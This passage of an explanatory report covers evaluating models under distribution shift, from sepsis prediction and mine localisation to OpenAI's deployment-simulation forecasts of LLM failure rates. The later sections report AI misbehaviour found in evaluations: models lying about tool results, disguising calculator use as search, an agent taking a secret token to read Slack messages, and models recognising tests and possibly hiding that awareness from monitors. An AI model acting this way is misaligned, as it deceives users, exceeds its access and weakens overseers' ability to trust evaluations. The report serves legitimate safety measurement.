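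The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. A different definition is a concept shift, which reweighting cannot correct. Wong and colleagues used criteria from Medicare and the CDC, the US public health agency, while Epic's definition relied on the treatment patients received, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. A member of the study team, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition taken from billing codes alone was imprecise.

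Testing at one outside hospital is also not enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external validations.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, whereas the second learns from local data and uses the Sepsis-3 definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC was much better, between 0.82 and 0.92, but results varied widely between institutions, and staff still received many alerts, most of them false. Because the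 second version is trained on local data, these results support the training method more than the model a fifth health system would get. The study recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients.

### Holding out whole devices, people and periods

A common test sets aside a random share of the records. Readings from the same patient, device or afternoon then appear in both the training and test data, and a model can score well by recognising their source. Holding out every record from a given patient, device or period prevents this.

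In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in two German mines, where phones cannot receive satellite signals. Minerals in the rock distort the earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place. The researchers trained neural networks to use a few seconds of a phone's magnetic readings to recognise which stretch of tunnel a person was in and which direction they were walking. The task is hard because the distortions are about the same size as the phone sensor's error.

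In the first mine, a historic silver mine, two people walked the galleries with three phones, and the networks had to choose among 95 classes. The tests became harder in four stages:

1. Random split: training and test readings come from the same walks.
2. New device: the test readings come from a phone that supplied no training data.
3. New person: both the person and the phone are absent from the training data.
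4. New period: the person held out in stage 3 returns after 34 months with a phone that was not on sale when the training data were recorded.

The researchers trained 112 configurations of the network in each of the first three ways. For each place, they measured precision, the share of the network's identifications of that place that were correct, and then averaged it over all places. The median precision was 0.992 on the random split, 0.797 on a new device and 0.532 with a new person. Within the same configuration, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new device and 0.41 for a new person. The test with a new person also changed the phone, so the 0.41 reflects both changes.

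The researchers repeated these stages with new networks in a former uranium mine. The best results were 0.999 on the random split, 0.83 on a new device and 0.61 with a new person. Each person always carried the same phones, so the effects of device and person are hard to separate. The researchers did not test networks trained in one mine on data from the other, so the study does not show how well a network works at a new site.

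Overlap between input windows explains part of the inflated score. A network's input is a window of up to 700 measurements, and two windows of that length that start one measurement apart share 99.86% of their content. A random split therefore puts near-copies of most test windows into the training data. Starting the windows 100 measurements apart instead of 2 lowered random-split precision by a median of 0.26, although some of that drop came from having less training data.

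A developer who compared designs by their random-split scores would also have chosen the wrong ones. In the silver mine, adding the phone's tilt to its magnetic readings raised precision by a median of 0.17 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.09 on a new device and by 0.05 with a new person. A plausible reason is that tilt helps to identify a particular walk instead of a place.

The retest after 34 months shows how much a reported loss of precision can depend on the scoring. With the best type of input, median precision fell from 0.656 to 0.187 when the 53 of 95 classes that people could no longer reach were counted as zero. On the 42 classes they could still reach, it was 0.422, about 18 times what guessing would achieve. Changes in the magnetic patterns account for at most the remaining loss of 23 points. The original markers were gone, so the researchers had to reconstruct their positions,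 which blurred the boundaries between neighbouring places and may also have lowered precision.

Scoring only the places that remain in the retest ignores wrong predictions of places outside it. Such predictions made up over 40% of the total for two groups of networks, so Platte and colleagues report their share next to the precision.

### Repeated training

Training a network involves chance, so the same configuration can produce good and bad models. Platte and colleagues trained some configurations up to 299 times. One configuration failed completely in 34 of 77 runs and scored between 0.067 and 0.746 in the others. Its mean precision of 0.325 was far above the chance level of about 0.011, and it passed a test of the mean with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. But its 5% quantile, the score that 95% of runs exceed, was 0.0003, about one-thirtieth of chance.

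Their release rule therefore requires the 5% quantile to exceed chance by a set factor. They tried factors of five and ten. In the retest, the rule also limits the share of predictions that point to places outside the test. Their main candidate passed the stricter version after 34 months, with a 5% quantile of 0.39 against a pass mark of 0.24. Setting a lower limit on this quantile with 95% confidence takes at least 59 training runs because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, the same reasoning as in the zero-failure rule. These runs would take 22 hours on the study's graphics processors.

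A gate needs to check the quantile when it approves a training procedure that will run again, as it does when each hospital fits its own sepsis model. A developer who releases one finished model can test that model instead, and such a test would have immediately exposed any of the 34 that failed.

A multiple of chance is also a weak safety standard. At a precision of 0.39, a network is wrong about six times in ten when it names a place. In the retest, at least half of the wrong answers were four or more segments (roughly 100 metres or more) away. The pass mark for guiding rescuers should depend on the consequences of such errors, and the researchers leave the choice of multiple to whoever deploys the system.

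The 299 runs also cannot make up for the small number of people and walks, because repeated training measures only the variation from training. Each mine had two people, and the retest consisted of two walks. Resampling the 42 places gave a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.48 for the same quantile, several times wider than the spread between runs.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

Held-out records contain only changes that have already happened. Testers can simulate other changes by converting units, using coarser diagnosis codes or adding noise to a measurement. They then compare the model's decisions for the same patient before and after the change. This comparison needs no new outcome data, because a change that leaves the patient's condition the same should not alter the decision.

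Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, combine such a test with others in a framework for clinical models. Its five dimensions, with their main default pass marks, are:

- Reliability: on average, fewer than 5% of decisions flip when the inputs change in form only.
- Inclusivity: the AUROC differs by no more than 0.05 between the best-served and worst-served groups.
- Sensitivity: no more than 10% of patients change category when the decision threshold moves anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.
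- Equity: the scores follow an independent measure of clinical need.
- Deployability: the model runs quickly enough and its explanations are consistent.

A model passes a dimension if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive and more data is needed. The equity result cannot block a release, because it depends on which measure of need is used.

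| Data | AUROC | Reliability (decisions flipped) | Inclusivity (AUROC gap) | Sensitivity (largest share reclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Diabetes admissions, 1999–2008 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| US health survey, 2023 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
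| US health survey, 2024 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| US examination survey, 2021–2023 | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |

All six models passed Deployability. In a seventh data set, a US telephone survey from 2024, moving the threshold reclassified up to 64.2% of people. None of the seven models passed every test, even though two had an AUROC above 0.96. The diabetes model had the most stable decisions but the lowest AUROC, so stability under altered inputs is not evidence that a model is useful.

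The gaps between groups are the most worrying result. The Sensitivity failures are harder to interpret, because lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reclassifies every patient who scores between the two. Any model with more than 10% of its patients in that range will fail. On the synthetic patients, moving the threshold by 0.05 reclassified only about 2%, so a hospital that plans to keep its threshold nearly fixed should test a narrower range.

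The Reliability results depend just as much on the changes that testers choose. For the synthetic patients, the changes were random noise and small rescalings of age. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the noise as a baseline that testers should replace with the coding changes they expect at their own site. They also drew every test set by a random 80/20 split, so none of these results shows how a model would perform at another hospital.

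### Running a shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the model receives live data at the hospital that plans to use it, but staff do not see its output. Old records have usually been cleaned, and they may include results that arrived hours after the model would have needed them. A shadow trial exposes missing inputs, delays and mismatched units, and shows how many alerts staff would receive on an ordinary night.

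A shadow trial, in which nobody acts on the model's output, also gives cleaner evidence on accuracy than the period after release. Once staff act on alerts, prompt treatment may prevent the outcome and make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

The trial can be short if the outcome is common. Michigan recorded about eight sepsis cases a day, so two weeks would supply roughly 110, enough to estimate a detection rate of 33% to within about nine percentage points. A group making up 5% of those cases would contribute only five or six, far too few to estimate its own detection rate. A shadow trial also can't show whether clinicians would trust the alerts, ignore them or treat patients better because of them, so measuring those effects takes a trial in which staff see the output.

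### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some outcomes take months to appear, or cost too much for experts to label. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a check for this situation. Despite its name, it does not screen individual requests or answers. It is a statistical test of whether a classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabelled set of cases has stayed within a chosen margin of its accuracy on the test data. The test works as follows:

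1. The developer computes signals of confidence for each prediction, such as the highest class probability or the gap between the top two classes.
2. On a separate labelled sample from the old setting, a logistic regression learns how these signals relate to the chance that a prediction is correct.
3. The regression estimates that chance for every test case and every new case, and the average over each set is its estimated accuracy.
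4. A non-inferiority test compares the two averages. It returns "suitable" if the drop is convincingly smaller than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Pouget and colleagues tried this method on satellite images, cell experiments and online comments, with a margin of zero and a 5% error level. The method wrongly accepted between 0% and 3.1% of the sets on which accuracy had fallen, though the uncertainty around the highest figure extends to about 12%. On the satellite images, it never accepted a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, in about 8,400 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests, because all the satellite comparisons, nearly 29,000, recombine the same 46 sets of new images and three trained classifiers, so they are far from independent.

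The method assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way in the new setting as in the old one. If a new scanner makes the classifier less accurate but no less confident, the estimated accuracy will not fall. The developer can correct for this error if its size is known. For example, if the permitted drop is 5 points and the estimate is accurate on the test data but 4 points too high at the new site, the developer can accept an estimated drop of only 1 point. Measuring the error requires labelled cases from the new site, which would also allow a direct estimate of accuracy there. The method is most useful for estimating accuracy on later unlabelled samples once the developer has measured its error on a small labelled one.

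It is also limited because it covers covariate shift but not prevalence shift, needs a representative sample from the user, and assesses average accuracy, which can hide rare but serious errors.

### When only some outcomes are known

Even old records rarely contain every outcome. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, and a hospital learns the result of a blood test only if a clinician ordered it. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels because earlier decisions determine which ones are known. A model tested only on people whose outcomes are known may look better or worse than it is.

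Suppose half of a hospital's 1,000 patients are old. Clinicians order a test for 400 of the 500 young patients but only 100 of the 500 old ones. If the model errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old, it makes 20 errors in each group among the 500 patients with known outcomes, an error rate of 8%. At a new hospital where 80% of patients are old, the true error rate would be 17%.

Ulichney and Coston correct for both problems together. Let D equal 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it is not, and let π(X) be the chance that it is known for a patient with features X. The reweighting formula then gains a second factor:

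Loss under Q = E_P[(q(X)/p(X)) · (D/π(X)) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

In the example, a young patient with a known outcome gets the weight 0.2/0.5 × 1/0.8 = 0.5, and an old one gets 0.8/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 8. The 20 errors among the young then count as 10, and the 20 among the old count as 160. The total is 170 errors in 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 17%.

Weights as large as 8 make the estimate unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore first predict the model's loss for each kind of patient and average these predictions over the patients at the new site. They use the weighted cases only to correct the predictions, so moderate errors in the weights or the predictions affect the result less.

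They tested the estimator on intensive-care records, using one hospital as the source and three with different patients as targets. When outcomes were simulated, so that the true loss was known, it had the least bias at all three targets. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly wrong. With real laboratory results, the uncorrected estimate of the loss for a marker of heart failure was well below their estimate at two of the hospitals. Nobody knows the true loss there, so this comparison shows that the correction changes the estimate but can't confirm that the corrected estimate is right.

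The correction requires every kind of patient to have had some chance of being tested. It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption fails when a clinician orders a test because a patient looks ill and does not record why. Like a changed link between input and outcome, this failure cannot be detected from the available data, and it biased every method in simulations.

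### Checking what the system does with the score

A model's scores may adapt well to a new population while the decisions based on them do not. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines rules for sorting lung cancer patients by their predicted risk of dying within two years. In this study, "releasing" a patient means passing the case on without human review. The researchers took models developed on one group of patients and applied them to a second group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 died.

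The rules use conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. Calibrating it on patients with known outcomes makes the set contain the true outcome about 90% of the time. The rules release patients whose set contains only survival and send all others to a human.

Before correction for the lower death rate, the rule built on clinical data sent every patient to review. After the correction, it sent only 42.5%, and its prediction sets still contained the true outcome 91% of the time. But the rule released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The 91% is an average over all patients, 77% of whom survived, so it doesn't show how often the sets were right for those who died. All the errors could fall on the 22.8% who died, so a 90% average guarantees that the sets contain the true outcome for only 1 − 0.10/0.228, or about 56%, of them.

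Setting separate thresholds for deaths and survivals cut those releases to 1.7% but sent 96% of patients back to review. This happened because the data included too few deaths. At the 90% level, the method needs at least nine deaths to set a usable threshold, and the 31 patients reserved for this step included about seven on average. Li and colleagues had divided the patients so that no outcome was used both to tune the rule and to test it. A hospital planning such a rule should therefore estimate how many deaths its data will include before deciding whether it has enough patients.

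The size of the failure is uncertain. Each evaluation group contained about 14 deaths, so 39% amounts to five or six people, and the 200 random splits all reuse the same 123 patients. In a second model, based on scans, the correction changed almost nothing, although the rule released 41% of the patients who died, both with and without the correction.

### Held-out sites are past sites

Held-out hospitals, devices and years all come from the past, so these tests may only show how a model handles changes that have already happened. The mine study gives this objection some support. The 112 matched configurations had a median precision of 0.99 on the random split and 0.53 with a new person, but only about 0.34 after 34 months on the places that were accessible. Holding out a person predicted the later result much better than the random split did, but was still too optimistic. Networks trained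 under the harder splits also did not deteriorate measurably less over time than the rest.

Adding held-out sites strengthens the evidence slowly, because the zero-failure rule applies to hospitals as well as to patients. If a model passes at all four hospitals tested, the 95% upper limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 53%. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 hospitals without a failure. Testing thousands of patients at each hospital does not make up for testing too few hospitals. The calculation also assumes that future hospitals resemble the tested ones.

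A test at the site avoids much of this problem and can lead to a fix for the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 in an external validation on 87,662 deliveries. Refitting the model to local data raised it to 0.75. An institution can therefore use the held-out tests to reject weak models early, then approve the rest one site at a time, after a shadow trial at each site. The trial's results will also become outdated, so the approval should set a date for the next test.

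## Forecasting a new policy's behaviour from records of the old one

A hospital can score any number of sepsis models on the same old records, because a model's prediction doesn't change whether the patient had sepsis. A policy that chooses actions is harder to test on records. If the old policy gave a patient drug A, nobody knows how that patient would have done on drug B, which the new policy may choose.

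Testers can give more weight to recorded cases in which the old policy took the action that the new one favours. If the policy is a language model, they can also run the new model on old requests and grade its answers.

### Reweighting recorded decisions

Statisticians call the weighting approach off-policy evaluation. For each case it needs a record of the situation x, the action a, whether harm followed (h = 1) or not (h = 0), and the probability with which the old policy chose that action. Each case gets the weight

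w = π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)

and the average of w × h estimates the new policy's harm rate.

Suppose the old policy chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse.

| | Action A | Action B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cases followed by harm | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Weight | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | |
| Weighted harms | 4 | 40 | 44 |

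The old policy led to harm in 2.6% of cases, and the estimate for the new one is 4.4%. Ten cases account for 40 of the 44 weighted harms. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much evidence remains after weighting. Here it is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308.

A gate should therefore use an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate. With a pass mark of 5%, the estimate of 4.4% for the new policy would pass, but the usual normal approximation puts the 95% upper limit at about 6.5%, which fails. That approximation can set the limit too low when a few large weights account for most of the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which here assumes only that the cases are independent and that no weight exceeds 4, gives a limit of about 20%. A bound that also uses the observed spread of the weighted outcomes gives about 11%.

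*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a bound of this latter kind, a lower limit on the average reward of an untried policy. A user can then refuse any change whose limit falls below the current policy's performance. Later methods reduce the noise by combining the weights with predicted outcomes, as Ulichney and Coston's estimator does. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) gives limits that stay valid however often the tester looks at the results.

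None of these methods provide evidence about an action the old policy never took. Suppose the new policy chooses A 20% of the time, B 70% and a new action C 10%. The weights for A and B are now 0.25 and 3.5, and the estimate drops to 3.9% because the records contain no harm from C. If C always causes harm, the true rate is 13.9%. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes this warning sign and gives an estimate of 4.3%.

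Unrecorded reasons for past decisions bias the estimate, as they do with selective labels. For example, if clinicians gave B to patients who looked sicker but didn't record that, B will appear more dangerous than it is.

For language models, the weights become unusable because the action is a whole reply. If the new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of the 200 words in a recorded reply, that reply gets a weight of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Most replies the new model would write are not in the records. But a developer can easily get those replies by sending the old requests to the new model, whereas a hospital can't treat last year's patients again. Many failures are also visible in the reply itself, so a grader can label them without waiting to see what happened to the user.

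### Deployment simulation in five steps

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI published a method of this kind called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and discard the rest.
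2. **Regenerate.** Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. **Forecast.** Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
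5. **Check.** After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Compare the rates, and look for failures missing from the list.

The simulation covers only one reply, so the earlier part of each conversation still reflects the old model and users' reactions to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

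They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only de-identified conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out business customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses. A GPT-5 model graded each final reply for 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it had not done.

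The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts were therefore not strictly pre-release, but knowledge of the outcomes couldn't influence them.

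### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the content categories. Across the three transitions between releases, 13 of the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%).

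Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category. No model failed on any of its extremism prompts, so it predicted no change there for any release. Without extremism, the simulation was right about 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts about 7. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, though the simulation was right about all four. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

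Predicting the rates themselves is harder. Williams and colleagues measure error as a ratio, so a prediction of 5 or 20 is off by a factor of 2 when the real rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release.

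That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and at about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates, so a forecast of no change would have scored almost as well. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of predicting no change |
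|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

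The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the prediction of no change. To test it, they scored each forecast p against the number of failures K found in N replies:

Score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation scored better (lower) in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Common failures affect this average most. The simulation scored much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These two differences nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

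The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This helps with a release decision less than it seems to, because the no-change prediction is by definition off by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

The simulation's rate forecasts were better than those from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This evidence is also weak. The researchers fitted a line through only three earlier models for each category to turn test scores into predicted rates. They also corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before the release gave p = 0.13.

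### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after the release by running GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own conversations. Any gap between these simulated rates and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The gap between GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's shows the effect of the change in conversations.

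The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this.

The mix of conversations still matters. In the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. They also warn that their results come from a series of similar models and may not hold for a release that gives users a major new ability.

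### Finding a failure nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model called its web browser to do arithmetic, but behaved as though it had searched for information. Anyone writing a test set before GPT-5.1 would have had no reason to include this behaviour. The researchers' automated audit found calculator hacking when they later ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have caught the behaviour before the real release. This was the only important new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result gives little indication of how well the audit finds rarer kinds.

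For GPT-5.4, researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of failure. They claim this rules out any new kind with a rate of about 0.003% or more. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and they assume the audit finds any failure that appears at least ten times. The zero-failure rule gives the same percentage for 100,000 samples, but it supports a much weaker claim, that a failure at that rate has a 95% chance of occurring at least once.

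### Whether the model can tell

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

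| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The classifier appeared to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for homework help. These results show that the simulated conversations looked natural to GPT-5.2. However, the model may have recognised some tests without writing that it had, and a later model may recognise them more easily.

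### Agents that use tools

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is much harder to replay than a chatbot. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each depends on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

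The researchers tested the realism by showing a judge model the real and simulated endings of a task and asking which was real. Without the extra information, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the instructions for both the imitating model and the judge over eight rounds. A stronger judge might still find differences, and a judge's failure to spot them doesn't prove that the agent under test would also miss them.

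### Forecasts at real releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to a new release, using conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI simulated both models on the same conversations and compared the results, which cancels any error that affects both equally. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%, and would give fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk.

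The company also ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to check the simulation against known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. But the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer who wants to complete the fifth step has to keep the old graders and software working until the real rates are known.

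The simulation of coding agents predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' use of the model. OpenAI's monitor rates misaligned actions from 0 to 4, and level 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's records.

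OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of running GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Chain of thought shows evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the two counts are treated as independent. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

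Evaluation awareness is more of a problem here than it was with GPT-5.2. The rate of awareness in the original conversations was 0.76%, less than a tenth of Astra's rate in the simulation. A judge model picked the simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this figure the better guide to awareness because the original conversations came from several models. But it measures what the judge notices, and Astra's chain of thought is more direct evidence of Astra's own awareness.

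Astra's written suspicions that it was being tested probably don't explain its advantage over Sol. They appeared in about 5,200 of its runs. If Astra avoided failures in all of those runs only because it suspected a test, Sol's average rate implies that it would otherwise have failed about seven times. That would bring Astra's total to 41, against Sol's 73. Astra's total could be higher if those tasks were unusually risky. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

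It is harder to rule out that Astra recognises tests without writing so in its chain of thought, a possibility raised in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and includes less incriminating material in it. The critique also points out that Astra's advantage over Sol was much smaller in realistic settings than in artificial ones. When OpenAI planted a forbidden target inside a hard hacking exercise, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In realistic office tasks, the gap was only twofold to threefold. The Codex simulation, with a roughly twofold gap, fits that pattern.

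OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping an earlier update (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, from OpenAI's own summary, that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If that trend continues, developers will have to measure awareness in each new simulation instead of relying on the reassuring figures for GPT-5.2.

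### What outsiders can do with public conversations

All the forecasts so far come from OpenAI, which tested its own method on data that nobody else can see. Outside evaluators could use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates in the new replies with those in real use.

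Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although they predate the behaviour.

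Some predictions were much less accurate than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates, and 95% of their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so it contains little that resembles agents' work.

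Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't detect the uncertainty in the chain of thought.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This agreement is surprising because Petri looks for serious misconduct in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly pick up ordinary faults,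 such as made-up facts and poor judgement about refusals. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models when judging replies. An outside evaluator can reasonably use WildChat to compare chatbots or to find problems worth investigating, but errors of this size make it a poor basis for a numerical pass mark.

### How much margin to leave

The published results for GPT-5.4 give a rough idea of how far below the tolerated rate a forecast should be. For 15 of the 20 categories, the forecast was within a factor of two of the real rate. The other five forecasts were too low, by factors of 2.2, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 21. A fourfold margin would have covered 19 of the 20 categories.

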